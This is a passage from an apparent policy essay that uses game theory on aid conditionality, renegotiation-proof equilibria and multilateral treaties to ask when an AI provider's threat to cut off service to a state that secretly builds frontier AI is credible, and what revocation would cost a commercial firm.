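Svensson (2000), in *When is foreign aid policy credible?*, applied this reasoning to governments. In his model, the recipient government first decides how much effort to put into reform. Reform is costly for the government but makes a good economic outcome more likely. The donor then sees the outcome and, because it cares about the poor, sends more aid if the country has done badly than if it has done well. The government foresees that successful reform would make its people better off but reduce its aid, so it makes less effort than it would if the aid were fixed.

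The government in this model cares about poverty and would carry out some reforms even without a donor. Before outcomes are known, the donor would like to promise more aid to countries that do well. But after a bad year, keeping that promise would mean withholding money from the people who need it most. In a 1997 version of the paper, Svensson argues that conditions on aid could partly solve this problem if the donor could bind itself to the promise.

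*Samaritan's Dilemma, Time-Inconsistency and Foreign Aid* (Kumar, 2014) sets out in detail a simpler model by Lindbeck and Weibull that shows how strong the effect can be. The recipient first chooses how much to save, and the donor then chooses how much to give. The donor values the recipient's welfare at a fraction λ of its own and gives until another dollar would do as much good at home as abroad.

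Suppose λ is one half and welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that an extra dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor. The donor then always leaves the recipient with half as much as it keeps. If the donor has 100 and the recipient has 20, the donor gives 20, leaving them with 80 and 40. If the recipient had saved enough to have 32, the donor would give only 12, leaving them with 88 and 44. The recipient would have 12 more of its own but end up only 4 better off, because it would lose 8 in aid. In general, each extra dollar the recipient has of its own reduces its aid by 1/(1 + λ) dollars, here about 67 cents.

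Both sides would do better if the donor could fix the amount in advance. The recipient would still save a little less than it would without aid, because aid makes it richer. Kumar uses "dilemma" only for the further reduction in saving that the recipient makes to attract more aid.

Svensson also looked at data from developing countries between 1970 and 1990. In the 1995 version, he reports that aid weakened governments' fiscal discipline and that fiscal difficulties brought in more aid. His model predicts this pattern, but other causes could produce it. A drought, for instance, could widen a country's budget deficit and attract aid without the government planning anything.

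Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only when help replaces the beneficiary's own effort. In his example, a farmer works four hours. If his household receives more food than it lacks, he cuts this to two, but if he has spare land and receives a tractor and training, he raises it to eight. An aid donor usually hopes for the increase, but the provider in an AI agreement wants the reduction, because it gives a state benefits in return for not doing something. Access to finished models, which reduces a state's need for a frontier model of its own, therefore suits the agreement better than computing power that would help the state build one.

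### How compassion differs from lost revenue

Lost fees and concern for the recipient's people both add to the revocation cost, but that concern can make an otherwise credible threat not credible. The provider in the first section would stop its grant after a defection to save 4 a year. If it also counts the harm to the recipient's people as a loss of 7, it gets −4 by continuing and −7 by revoking, so it continues.

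The same concern that makes the provider easier for defectors to exploit also makes it more dependable for loyal recipients. The provider's payoff from stopping the grant to a state that has kept its word is now −1 instead of 6, while its payoff from continuing is 2, so it is no longer tempted to stop.

Such a provider can still be willing to revoke to impress other states, but it has to be more patient. A discount factor above 0.4 was enough when the provider stood to lose only the fees. If harm to the public adds 20 to the revocation cost, the factor has to be above 0.8.

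Harm to people also raises a moral question that lost revenue does not. In Buchanan's story, the person who goes hungry is the one who refused to work, and he can end his hunger by working. But a patient in a defecting state did not start the secret AI project and cannot stop it. Buchanan's case for courage is therefore much weaker when the cutoff hurts people who had no part in the decision to defect.

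Their suffering also might not sway the government that made the decision. Suppose clinics are the only users of the service, and a cutoff would do 40 units of harm to the public. A government that counts a tenth of this harm as its own loses 4 from a cutoff but gains 5 by defecting, so it defects even if it is certain of a cutoff. A provider that counts a quarter of the harm loses 10, plus its fees, so the cutoff would hurt it more than the government it wants to deter.

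Recipients can exploit a provider's reluctance to harm people. A recipient has to buy more to increase the fees the provider would lose, but it may be able to increase the harm from a cutoff just by connecting its hospitals before its ministries. After a cutoff, it could also reserve its remaining computing power for the army and blame the provider for what happens to hospital patients.

### The record of conditional lending

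The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have long made loans conditional on economic reforms, so their lending records show whether they withhold money when borrowers don't carry out the reforms. *Reputation Concerns in Aid Conditionality* (Berlinschi, 2007) cites a 1992 World Bank finding that borrowers met about 50 per cent of the conditions, but the Bank released nearly 100 per cent of the loans.

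If those figures are right, borrowers had little reason to fear losing the money. The numerical example requires revocation after at least half of all defections, and the Bank's rate was close to zero. The release figure may exaggerate the Bank's leniency, since a payment that arrives a year late still counts as released. The compliance figure probably overstates how much the conditions changed governments' behavior. Two studies that Berlinschi cites, by Killick and colleagues (1998) and Dijkstra (2002), found that governments met only the conditions that served their own interests. Governments might have made many of those reforms anyway.

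According to Berlinschi, Dreher concluded in 2002 that the World Bank almost never cancelled a programme, even when the borrower had obviously not complied. A 2003 study by Svensson found no significant relationship between a government's reform effort and the share of promised money it received.

Berlinschi also cites cases collected by the economist William Easterly. Zambia received twelve adjustment loans, which lenders give in return for economic reforms, from the World Bank and the IMF between 1980 and 1994. Its inflation was above 40 per cent in all but two years from 1985 to 1996. Pakistan received 22 such loans between 1970 and 1997. Every one required it to reduce its budget deficit, which stayed at 7 per cent of national income. Easterly was criticising the lenders, so his cases may not be typical, but they show how long lenders can keep lending.

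Donors had considerable power in principle. Villanger (2003), in *Company interests and foreign aid policy*, notes that a typical low-income country received aid worth 7 or 8 per cent of its national income. Ravi Kanbur, who represented the World Bank in Ghana, called the donors' inability to use this power "the weakness of strength".

*Recipient Governments' Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid Conditionality* accepts that aid conditions cannot make an unwilling government carry out lasting reform, but argues that donors can still influence policy through aid. This is more encouraging for donors than for an AI provider, because a donor may be content with a small improvement in policy, whereas a state's promise not to build frontier AI is of little use if the state keeps only part of it.

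It is hard to say how much of the lenders' leniency came from compassion. Berlinschi lists several other explanations. A lender may keep paying so that the borrower can repay its old loans. Officials who leave money unspent may get a smaller budget the next year, and companies with contracts in the country may press the lender to keep paying. Any of these would also produce a high release rate, so the rate alone cannot show that the Samaritan's dilemma caused it.

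Berlinschi adds her own explanation, which is that large donors divide their work among country departments. The department that refuses to pay bears the loss, while every department benefits from the donor's tougher reputation. In the numerical example, one office would lose 4 in fees by cutting off a defector, and a different office would gain the 6 from the next state's restraint. In her model, a department that looks only at its own results punishes only when it prefers to. A central office may punish even when it would rather pay, provided that the loss from punishing is small enough and the next recipient is likely enough to respond. An AI provider could make the same mistake by leaving the decision to the team that runs its health projects in the defecting state.

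#### When donors did stop paying

Donors have sometimes suspended budget support, which is aid paid directly into a government's budget. Several suspended it for Rwanda in 2012 over reports that the country was backing the M23 rebels in eastern Congo, and donors withheld it from Tanzania in 2014 after a corruption scandal in its energy sector. Both affairs were public, so donor governments would have found it awkward to explain to their own voters why they were still paying. Continuing the aid, as well as stopping it, therefore had drawbacks for the donors. The same might be true for an AI provider whose customer was openly building a forbidden model.

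Money for a general budget is also easier to withhold than food or medicine, because nobody can say which patient or pupil will go without. Switching off a hospital's account is harder for an AI provider, because it knows exactly who will go without.

Most of the decline in budget support had little to do with punishment. Swedlund and Lierl (2020), in *The rise and fall of budget support*, give worldwide totals of $11.5 billion in 1990, $98.6 billion in 2002 and just over $10 billion in 2013. They link the fall to austerity after the financial crisis and the election of European governments that were less keen on aid. From more than 80 interviews in Rwanda and Tanzania, they conclude that donors' failure to deliver what they had promised was a major frustration for recipient governments. Uganda's budget planners reduce donors' promises by a set factor before relying on them.

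Together with the record of conditional lending, this suggests that a provider can be both too lenient with defectors and unreliable towards everyone else, which is about the worst combination for deterrence.

### When hospitals and schools depend on the service

Cutting off an AI service could be a harder decision than withholding a loan, because withholding a loan usually causes delays, while shutting off an API could stop part of a hospital's work within minutes. The harm depends on what staff can still do without the service. Teachers who lose an AI tutor can go back to textbooks for a term, but a pensions office that has replaced its clerks with AI may be unable to pay anybody next week.

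Some dependence is useful to the provider, because losing the service is a weak threat to a recipient that gets little from it. But as dependence grows, the value of the service rises and the chance of revocation falls, and deterring defection still requires the product of the two to be at least 5. The numbers in this table are invented.

| How the recipient uses the service | Value of the service | Chance of revocation | Expected loss |
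|---|---|---|---|
| Staff find it convenient | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Public bodies use it heavily but have a fallback | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Hospitals and pensions cannot run without it | 40 | 10% | 4 |

The provider has the most leverage in the middle case. In the last case, the recipient would lose twice as much from a cutoff, but it defects because it does not believe the provider would cut it off. More dependence increases the provider's leverage only while the value of the service rises faster than the chance of revocation falls.

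Whether a provider is willing to carry out a cutoff probably depends more on the harm in the first few days than on the total loss. A government might accept slowing another country's economy over several years, but it will find it much harder to accept deaths in the first week for which it would be blamed. An agreement could therefore require hospitals to keep trained staff and paper procedures, and to practise working without the AI. This would protect patients while still leaving the recipient with a slower and more expensive health service after a cutoff. If the fallback were an equally good model from another supplier, however, the recipient would lose almost nothing and the provider would have no leverage.

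### Should essential services be exempt?

One answer is to promise never to cut off hospitals, emergency services or other essential users. There is a precedent in United Nations Security Council Resolution 2664, which exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in the Council's sanctions in December 2022. Such a promise protects patients, who should not suffer for a decision they did not make. It also gives the provider one less reason to hesitate before cutting off other users.

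The exemption also makes defection less painful. Suppose essential uses account for 4 of the 10 that the service is worth to the recipient. After a cutoff, a defector would keep that 4 and the 5 it gained by defecting, for a total of 9, just under the 10 it gets from restraint. To be deterred, the recipient would therefore have to think revocation at least 83 per cent likely, compared with 50 per cent without the exemption. If essential uses made up more than half the value, even a certain cutoff of the rest would not deter defection.

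On deterrence alone, then, the exemption is worthwhile if the full threat is not believable and the smaller one is very believable. The first condition seems likely to hold wherever hospitals depend heavily on the service. If nobody thinks the provider would cut them off, promising not to loses little deterrence. The second condition is harder to meet, because the exemption removes only the humanitarian reason for continuing service. If fees are proportional to use, the provider would still lose 2.4 a year by cutting off the other users.

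AI is also easier to divert than food or medicine. A general model that summarises patients' records can also write code for a secret AI project, and a government that wants to keep its access has an incentive to describe more of its offices as essential. The exemption would therefore have to cover particular tasks, up to a fixed volume, rather than whole institutions. The example of Sescon's farmer supports such a limit, since his hours are still four when the food he receives only makes up what his household lacks.

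The provider could go further and supply some essential tools as downloads. A program that only reads X-rays is of little use to a frontier project, and once the hospital has its own copy, the provider cannot take it away. Recipients would not have to trust a promise to spare their patients, and the provider could keep general-purpose access on an API that it can switch off. For tasks that need the most capable general models, the provider would still have to choose between keeping its threat and protecting the patients.

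## Renegotiation: why both sides may agree to drop a punishment

A state that has lost its service can offer to return to restraint if the provider restores it. Both may prefer this deal to continuing the punishment, because the state regains its service and the provider ends a cutoff that costs it money every year. A state that expects such a deal has little to fear from a cutoff, even if the provider would carry it out without an offer.

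The problem is easiest to see when the threat otherwise works. As discussed earlier, a provider may have reason to revoke a benefit because other states are watching. It may also have reason to do so because it expects to deal with the same recipient for many more years.

### Two years without service

Suppose the bargain has no fixed end, and the provider decides on each year's service before it learns what the recipient did that year, because inspections take time. This changes one thing in the running example: a defector now always gets a year at 15 before a cutoff begins.

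The two sides settle on a plan in which the provider serves as long as the recipient shows restraint. If the recipient defects, the provider revokes the service for two years. The recipient keeps defecting during that time because it has nothing to lose, and then it returns to restraint and the provider restores the service. If the provider ever fails to revoke when it should, the recipient concludes that it can defect freely and does so from then on, while the provider keeps serving for the fees.

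Over three years, the recipient receives 10 each year if it shows restraint, but 15, 5 and 5 if it defects. After that, its payoffs are the same either way. Defecting therefore gains it 5 immediately and loses it 5 in each of the next two years. With a discount factor of *d*, it prefers restraint if 5*d* + 5*d*<sup>2</sup> is at least 5, which requires a *d* of at least 0.62. A single year of revocation would not deter any recipient that discounts the future at all.

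A provider that revokes gets nothing for two years and 10 a year afterwards. If it gives in, it gets 4 a year forever. In present value, revoking is worth 10*d*<sup>2</sup>/(1 − *d*) and giving in is worth 4/(1 − *d*), so the provider revokes if *d*<sup>2</sup> is at least 0.4, which means *d* is at least 0.63. If both sides are this patient, the plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the threat that failed in a single year now seems credible.

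The provider and the recipient would both prefer to skip the punishment. With a discount factor of 0.9, carrying it out is worth 81 to the provider and 90.5 to the recipient, counted from the start of the cutoff. Returning to restraint and service at once is worth 100 to each. Subgame perfection does not rule out a punishment that both sides would rather skip, because it only considers departures by one player at a time.

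If the provider and recipient can agree to forget one defection, they can agree to forget the next. A recipient that expects this gets 15 in any year it defects and is never punished, so it defects every year, and the restraint both sides wanted to return to disappears. Banning renegotiation in the agreement would not help, since the two sides could agree to lift the ban.

Other recipients may still give the provider a reason to carry out its threat. The provider gains 19 by forgiving the defector, but it would lose 54 if another state saw this and defected every year from then on. A secret pardon avoids this loss, so decisions about service need to be as public as inspection findings.

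### Weak and strong renegotiation-proofness

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, proposed two tests for threats of this kind. Both concern continuations. A continuation is the part of a plan that applies from some point onward, given what has happened so far. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is better for both players than another. The two-year plan fails this test because one of its continuations begins with a cutoff, another begins with restraint and service, and both players prefer the second.

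An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is better for both players than another of its continuations. It is strongly renegotiation-proof if, in addition, none of its continuations is worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

Under both tests, the past can still affect what players do. Otherwise no threat would work, because a defection is always in the past by the time anyone responds to it. Farrell and Maskin allow a defection to move the players from one continuation to another as long as the move does not hurt both players, so a punishment can survive if the punisher prefers it to forgiveness.

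An equilibrium can pass both tests without being good for the provider. If the recipient defects every year and the provider always serves, the payoffs are 15 and 4 forever. This plan has only one continuation, so it is weakly renegotiation-proof. It is also strongly renegotiation-proof, because no outcome in the example gives both players more.

Theorists dispute which test is right. Some games have no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium, and Farrell and Maskin concede that the strong test may be too demanding, because the rival plan it relies on might not be believable either. The weak test has problems too. Ray (2006) shows in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that players who expect future play to come from a given set of equilibria can sometimes use that expectation to support an even better outcome today, which casts doubt on the original set. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) say in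 *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* that there is much less dispute that a believable plan must at least pass the weak test.

### What a punishment has to achieve

Theorem 1 in Farrell and Maskin's paper gives a way to check whether an agreement can pass the weak test. Start with a pair of agreed average payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure against a hostile partner. For each player, look for a way to play the yearly game that could serve as its punishment. The punishment has to meet two conditions:

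- The punished player gets less than its agreed payoff, even if it cheats on the punishment.
- The other player gets at least its own agreed payoff.

Let *v<sub>i</sub>* be player *i*'s agreed payoff and *a<sup>i</sup>* the actions that punish player *i*. Let *c<sub>i</sub>*(*a<sup>i</sup>*) be the most that *i* can get while the other player, *j*, does its part, and *g<sub>j</sub>*(*a<sup>i</sup>*) what *j* gets. The conditions are *c<sub>i</sub>*(*a<sup>i</sup>*) < *v<sub>i</sub>* and *g<sub>j</sub>*(*a<sup>i</sup>*) ≥ *v<sub>j</sub>*. If punishments that meet these conditions exist for both players, sufficiently patient players can sustain the agreement. Whatever the discount factor, an agreement can pass the weak test only if the conditions hold with the first relaxed to *c<sub>i</sub>*(*a<sup>i</sup>*) ≤ *v<sub>i</sub>*.

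In the proof, the players repeat these actions for a number of years as a punishment and then return to the agreement. If the offender cheats during that time, the punishment starts again. The offender cannot do well by resisting, and the other player has no reason to end the punishment early.

Farrell and Maskin's published proof contained a mistake. Some agreed payoffs can be reached only by alternating between outcomes over the years, and Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, gave a counterexample in which their method of alternating does not work. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2018), in *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, supplied a correct proof with a slightly stricter condition. As Kivinen and Kuzmics explain, at least one of the two punishers must now get strictly more than its agreed payoff. The error does not affect the running example, where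 the players can reach each agreement discussed here without alternating and the stricter condition also holds.

### Why full restraint fails

In the example, suppose the provider punishes the recipient by serving it with probability *x*. If the recipient defects, it gets 5 from defecting and 10*x* from the service. If the recipient shows restraint, the provider gets 6 from that and 4*x* in fees.

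An agreement on full restraint and full service gives each side 10. To get 10 during the punishment as well, the provider needs 6 + 4*x* to equal 10, so *x* must be 1. The provider must therefore serve a complying state in full, which is no punishment. A state that receives full service can get 15 by defecting, which is more than 10, so the first condition fails at any level of patience.

The provider can do better by asking for less restraint. Suppose it serves every year but the agreement lets the recipient defect in a share *y* of the years. On average, the recipient gets 10 + 5*y* and the provider gets 10 − 6*y*. The punishment must keep 5 + 10*x* below 10 + 5*y* and 6 + 4*x* at or above 10 − 6*y*. So *x* must be less than 0.5 + 0.5*y* but at least 1 − 1.5*y*, which is possible only if *y* is more than one quarter.

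At exactly one quarter, the agreed payoffs would be 11.25 and 8.5. The provider can therefore get just under 8.5, with the recipient defecting slightly more than a quarter of the time. To punish an unauthorised defection, the provider would supply the service with a probability of about 5/8 while the state showed full restraint. The provider would still get about 8.5, and a state that cheated would get no more than about 11.25. (Farrell and Maskin assume that each player can afterwards check the odds the other used. Supplying five-eighths of the service every year would avoid this if the payoffs shrank in proportion.)

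A provider cannot avoid this limit by agreeing to supply less from the start. It would still have to tolerate defection at least a quarter of the time, because a smaller service would also leave it with less to take away. The minimum share of time spent in defection is *g*/(*g* + *sh*/*f*), where *g* is the gain from defecting, *s* the value of the service, *h* the value of restraint to the provider and *f* the fees it earns. With fees of 1 instead of 4, this share falls from 25 to about 8 per cent. If the provider pays to supply the service, as in the grant version of the example, full restraint passes the test, because a year of restraint leaves the provider better off without the grant than with it.

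The 8.5 shows how much of the bargain the provider loses if the two sides can renegotiate and the provider can punish only by withholding a profitable service. It is not a proposal, since a treaty that let a state build frontier AI one year in four would be close to worthless.

Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that almost every game between two patient players has at least one efficient equilibrium that is weakly renegotiation-proof. The running example has many, but they all favour the recipient, which gets between 11.25 and 15. Kivinen and Kuzmics found a similar pattern between a politician and a better-informed official. The politician could get full honesty and make full use of it if threats to ignore a dishonest official were believable. Once the two can renegotiate, the politician has to accept decisions that partly suit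 the official.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma is different

Farrell initially conjectured, in 1983, that renegotiation would destroy all cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both players would gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. According to a review of van Damme's published article, *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), the conjecture was "spectacularly wrong". *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986) explains in its abstract that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that is better for each than what they could secure alone, using punishments that always benefit the punisher.

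In Farrell and Maskin's version of the game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets −1 and the other gets 3. After cheating, a player can make amends by cooperating for one round while its partner does not. The partner gets 3 instead of the usual 2, so it does not want to forgive the cheater without this penance. The cheater accepts −1 because refusing would bring it 0 and leave it with the same penance to do in the next round.

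This works if the discount factor is at least one third. Threatening to end cooperation forever requires the same minimum, so the chance to renegotiate does not make cooperation harder for these players to sustain. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, acknowledged that van Damme had refuted the early claim and confirmed that cooperation survives at exactly the same discount factors.

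The AI provider is worse off than an injured player in the prisoner's dilemma, who gains by withholding cooperation from a repentant partner. The provider could ask a defector to make amends by showing restraint for a year without service, but it would lose its fees and get only 6 that year instead of 10.

A punisher does not have to profit from a punishment, however, if it loses nothing by carrying it out. In Ray's example, a lender can choose which of two projects a borrower invests in. The lender earns the same interest on both, but the borrower earns less on one. After a default, the lender can insist on the worse project and has no reason to relent. The threat disappears once the loan is too large for the worse project, because insisting on it would then cost the lender interest too. Lending falls back to its smallest size and has to build up again. An AI provider would be in the lender's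 position if it could make the service worse for a defector without losing any fees.

### A surcharge for coming back

The provider can also charge a defector for its return. Suppose a state that has defected must go back to restraint and, for one year, pay a surcharge of 6 on top of the normal fees. The provider begins that year's service only after the state has paid. The state gets 4 that year and the provider gets 16, after which both return to 10.

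If the state pays the surcharge and defects anyway, it gets 15 − 6 = 9. If it refuses to pay and defects without the service, it gets 5. Cheating therefore brings the state at most 9, less than its agreed payoff of 10. The provider's 16 is more than the provider's own agreed payoff. Full restraint now meets both of Farrell and Maskin's conditions.

| Punishment of the recipient | Most it can get by cheating | What the provider gets | Can it support (10, 10)? |
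|---|---|---|---|
| No service while the state defects | 5 | 0 | No |
| No service while the state shows restraint | 5 | 6 | No |
| Full service while the state shows restraint | 15 | 10 | No |
| The same, with a surcharge of 6 paid in advance | 9 | 16 | Yes |

One year of the surcharge deters a state whose discount factor *d* is at least 5/6 (about 0.83). The state gains 5 now by defecting and loses 6 next year, so it shows restraint if 6*d* is at least 5. The same threshold applies if it considers paying the surcharge and then defecting again. The provider has no reason to take the money and withhold the service, because doing so would bring it 12 instead of 16.

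The surcharge has to be more than 5, or the state could pay it, defect and be no worse off than under restraint. A surcharge of 10 would deter a less patient state, one with a discount factor of only 0.5. A surcharge above 10 would require more patience again, because refusing to pay would become more tempting than defecting in the first place.

Unlike a cutoff, the surcharge leaves the two sides' combined payoff at 20, the same as in an ordinary year, and only changes how they divide it. No outcome in the example gives them more than 20 together, so they cannot both gain by dropping the surcharge, and the plan is also strongly renegotiation-proof.

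*Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments* (Baliga and Evans, 2000) proves more generally that if two players can pay each other and are patient enough, they can sustain any efficient outcome that beats what each could secure alone, and that it will pass the strong test. The proof assumes that each player has more than three times the game's largest payoff available every year. It also assumes that the players choose their payments and their other actions at the same time, so an offender can cheat and keep its money in one move. In the example, that would let the state take 15 during its punishment, which payment in advance prevents.

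#### Problems with the surcharge

The provider now earns more after a defection than before it. A government that can accuse a state based on secret intelligence could gain 6 from a false accusation, which adds to the risk of wrongful punishment that weakens deterrence. Paying the surcharge to a neutral fund would remove this incentive, but the provider would then get 10 whether or not it insisted on the surcharge. The state could offer the provider 1 to waive it, and both would be better off.

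The money also has to matter to whoever decides on the service. If a company collects the surcharge but a government makes that decision, the government might still forgive the state to please an ally. A deposit made before any defection would at least spare the provider from having to collect money from an unwilling state.

A punished player may also resist the payments out of pride. Baliga and Evans recognise that it may find them so unfair that it would give up some of its own payoff to resist, though they assume that players only want to maximise their payoffs. They add that the player agreed to the rules beforehand, but a government that denies having broken its promise is unlikely to find this persuasive.

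### If defection cannot be reversed

The surcharge and the two-year cutoff both assume that the state can undo its defection. When it returns to restraint, it must give up the 5 it gained, and its restraint must again be worth 6 to the provider. This is plausible if inspectors find a half-built data centre or stop a training run in its first weeks. Once the state has trained a frontier model, it can promise to delete the model, but copies are easy to hide and the engineers will remember how they built it.

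If the defection is permanent, revocation no longer leads back to (10, 10). A provider that considers only its dealings with that state then has no reason to give up its fees, however patient it is.

The provider could still raise the price permanently. Service to a state that has defected for good is worth 15 to the state and 4 to the provider, compared with 5 and 0 without service, so they have 14 to divide. If they split it equally, the state gets 12 and the provider gets 7, which means a price rise of only 3. The state still gets more than the 10 it would have got from restraint. To bring the state down to 10, the provider would have to capture 9 of the 14, or about 64 per cent. Whether a price rise deters defection therefore depends on the two sides' relative bargaining power.

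An agreement can make defection easier to reverse by catching it early. Rules against unregistered chip clusters, for example, would let the provider act before a state has anything it cannot give back. Once a forbidden model exists, the provider must rely on its reputation with other states or on a penalty that does not depend on its own decision.

### What happens when negotiations fail

The two tests assume that players who could both gain from a new deal always find it. Miller and Watson object in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation* that real negotiators often fail to agree and hurt themselves in the meantime, as when workers strike or a firm locks them out. In their model, each period starts with talks in which the players can pay each other. If the talks fail, no money changes hands and the players may act wastefully until they talk again. If they agree,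 they choose the best plan available and divide the gain over disagreement according to their bargaining power.

A costly cutoff can therefore matter in this model even if it never happens. It determines what each side would get if talks broke down, and so how much each can demand. Miller and Watson show that how bargaining power is divided can greatly affect how much the players achieve together. Under the older tests, bargaining power has no role because the players have nothing left to negotiate over.

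Their objection reveals a weakness in the surcharge. If the state refuses to pay and the provider withholds the service for a full year, the provider loses the 10 it would have earned in a normal year, and the surcharge will bring it only 6 when the state pays. It would have done better to waive the surcharge at the start of the standoff. A state that expects a waiver next year has reason to refuse to pay, since it gets 5 during the standoff and would get only 4 by paying. Farrell and Maskin's theorem does not account for this problem because it treats everything that happens within a year as a single step.

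If the state can pay at any time and have its service back the next day, the provider loses only 10 multiplied by the fraction of the year the dispute lasts. Ignoring discounting, the provider does better to insist on the 6 as long as it expects the state to pay within about seven months. The agreement should therefore let a state regain service by paying at any time, instead of making it wait for an annual review.

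In *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Safronov (2025) describes another model with explicit negotiation, which he developed with Bruno Strulovici. Players get occasional chances to negotiate, and a punishment lasts only until the next one, when they return to efficient cooperation even if this forgives a cheater early. Safronov and Strulovici look for the shortest punishment that can still sustain cooperation, and find that each player's payoff is then proportional to what it could gain by defecting. In an AI agreement, this would give a state a reason to build up its ability to defect, since having more to gain from defecting would get it better terms. Their result applies only where punishment has to be wasteful, so a working surcharge would remove this incentive.

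Theorists have also considered agreements that are harder to renegotiate. Farrell and Maskin describe work by de Marzo in which the original plan has the force of a social norm, and either player can insist on going back to it at any time. Many more threats survive renegotiation under this assumption. In a related model by Asheim, a player who agrees to drop a punishment takes a risk because the other can cheat under the new deal and then demand a return to the old rules. An AI treaty might gain this kind of authority if officials on both sides came to see its penalties as the only legitimate response to a defection, but it is unlikely to have that authority in its first years, before anyone has been penalized.

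### Several providers

A state that buys from several providers can try to renegotiate with each separately. Suppose two providers each supply half of the service in the example. If both cut the state off, it loses 10 a year. If one secretly resumes service, the state loses only 5, which is no more than it gains by defecting.

Earlier researchers thought such side deals would seriously weaken collective punishment. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, for example, studied medieval merchant guilds that boycotted rulers who failed to protect guild members' property. Individual merchants could undermine a boycott by resuming trade on their own.

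Ali, Miller and Yang (2017) are more optimistic in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*. In their model, pairs of players meet at random times and each player decides how much costly effort to make for the other's benefit. A player who cheats must work for its partner at its next meeting and get nothing back. Everyone else keeps cooperating, and the cheater resumes cooperating after this punishment. The partner at that meeting gains from the punishment, so the two would not both agree to drop it.

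In this model, the chance to renegotiate does not reduce cooperation if everyone sees all dealings. If players see only their own dealings, it reduces cooperation somewhat, but the share of the gains lost shrinks towards zero as the community grows. Ali and colleagues also study a central player who deals with many others. There, the chance to renegotiate does not reduce cooperation even when each relationship is private, provided the others can tell one another how the central player has behaved.

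That last case is the closest to a state with several AI providers. It suggests that the providers should tell each other whether the state has defected and whether it has paid its surcharge, and that the first provider to resume service should collect the surcharge. Side deals looked more harmful in earlier models partly because those models left out this kind of one-sided compensation.

The parallel is limited because a cheater in the model hurts only the partner it cheats, while a secret AI project threatens all the providers at once. If one provider took a payment and resumed service without ensuring that the state returned to restraint, most of the harm would fall on the other providers. The providers would therefore have to agree on what counts as a return to restraint, as well as share information about who has paid.

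### Treaties among many states

When the provider is a coalition, its members may also agree to overlook a defection. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, argues that diplomats who meet face to face will not pass up a better deal, so a treaty has to survive renegotiation by all its members.

In a simple version of his model, each country that cooperates gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1 and pays a cost of *c*, which is more than 1. If all *N* countries cooperate, each gets *N* − *c*. To punish a defector, the others stop cooperating while the defector makes amends by cooperating alone. Each punisher then gets the 1 that the defector provides. They will carry out the punishment only if 1 is at least *N* − *c*, so *N* can be no more than *c* + 1.

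If cooperating costs 2.5, three countries can sustain full cooperation, which is worth 0.5 to each. Four countries would each gain 1.5, but they would rather forgive a defector than give that up, so the agreement fails. For 200 countries to succeed, the cost would have to be at least 199, and each could gain no more than 1. Barrett concludes that nearly all the world's states can fully cooperate only when they gain little from it. He had reached a similar conclusion about environmental resources shared by many countries in an earlier paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

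He treats all countries as identical and considers only whether cooperation can be complete, so his model does not rule out a useful partial agreement. Farrell and Maskin doubted whether their tests were right for more than two players, since some of the players might make their own deal.

The result is still a warning for a treaty to pause frontier AI. If members could punish a violation only by resuming their own development, the threat would be least believable when the pause was most valuable. Withdrawing computing power or model access from the offender is a better punishment, because it leaves the pause in place among everyone else. The members would still lose the offender's fees, but they would not recreate the danger the treaty was meant to prevent.

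Barrett contrasts the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade between members and non-members, and nearly every country has joined. The Kyoto Protocol has no comparable way to deter countries from staying out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty follows the Montreal pattern, as it would make it hard for non-members to buy AI chips.

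Barrett also argues that high compliance does not show that treaties can do without sanctions. Some legal scholars hold that states generally obey the treaties they sign because international norms require it. Barrett shows that this would hardly help even if it were true, because no norm obliges a state to sign or to remain a member. In his model, the worst a member can do is behave as if it had left, so a threat that keeps states from leaving will also keep them from cheating. An AI agreement that punished secret violations but let a state withdraw and keep its benefits would have no such threat, because a state that wanted to build a frontier model could give notice and leave.

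## What a commercial AI firm loses by cutting off a state

For a company, the revocation cost combines several gains and losses, which can push it close to zero or well above the 4 in the running example. The company loses the state's fees, but it saves some running costs and may be able to sell the freed computing capacity to somebody else. It may also lose data centres in the state's territory, pay penalties for breaking contracts, lose the state as an investor, and lose customers elsewhere who no longer trust it. As a sum:

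revocation cost = fees lost − running costs saved − earnings from the freed capacity + losses on local data centres + contract penalties + cost of replacing lost investment + profit lost on customers who leave

The firm's loss is reduced by what it earns from selling the freed capacity to a new buyer, minus the cost of running it for that buyer. The loss on a data centre is what it would still have earned, not what it cost to build.

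### Fees, and machines the firm must pay for anyway

Anthropic published figures for several of these items when it applied to list its shares in October 2026. Its revenue for the first half of that year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a short item on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场*). If that share has held, foreign customers now pay Anthropic nearly $11 billion a year. They are spread across many countries, so most single states probably account for a few per cent of its revenue or less.

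Eastmoney reports that about 47 per cent of 2025 sales came through distributors such as Amazon and Google. A cutoff has to bind these distributors as well, and they also lose money from it.

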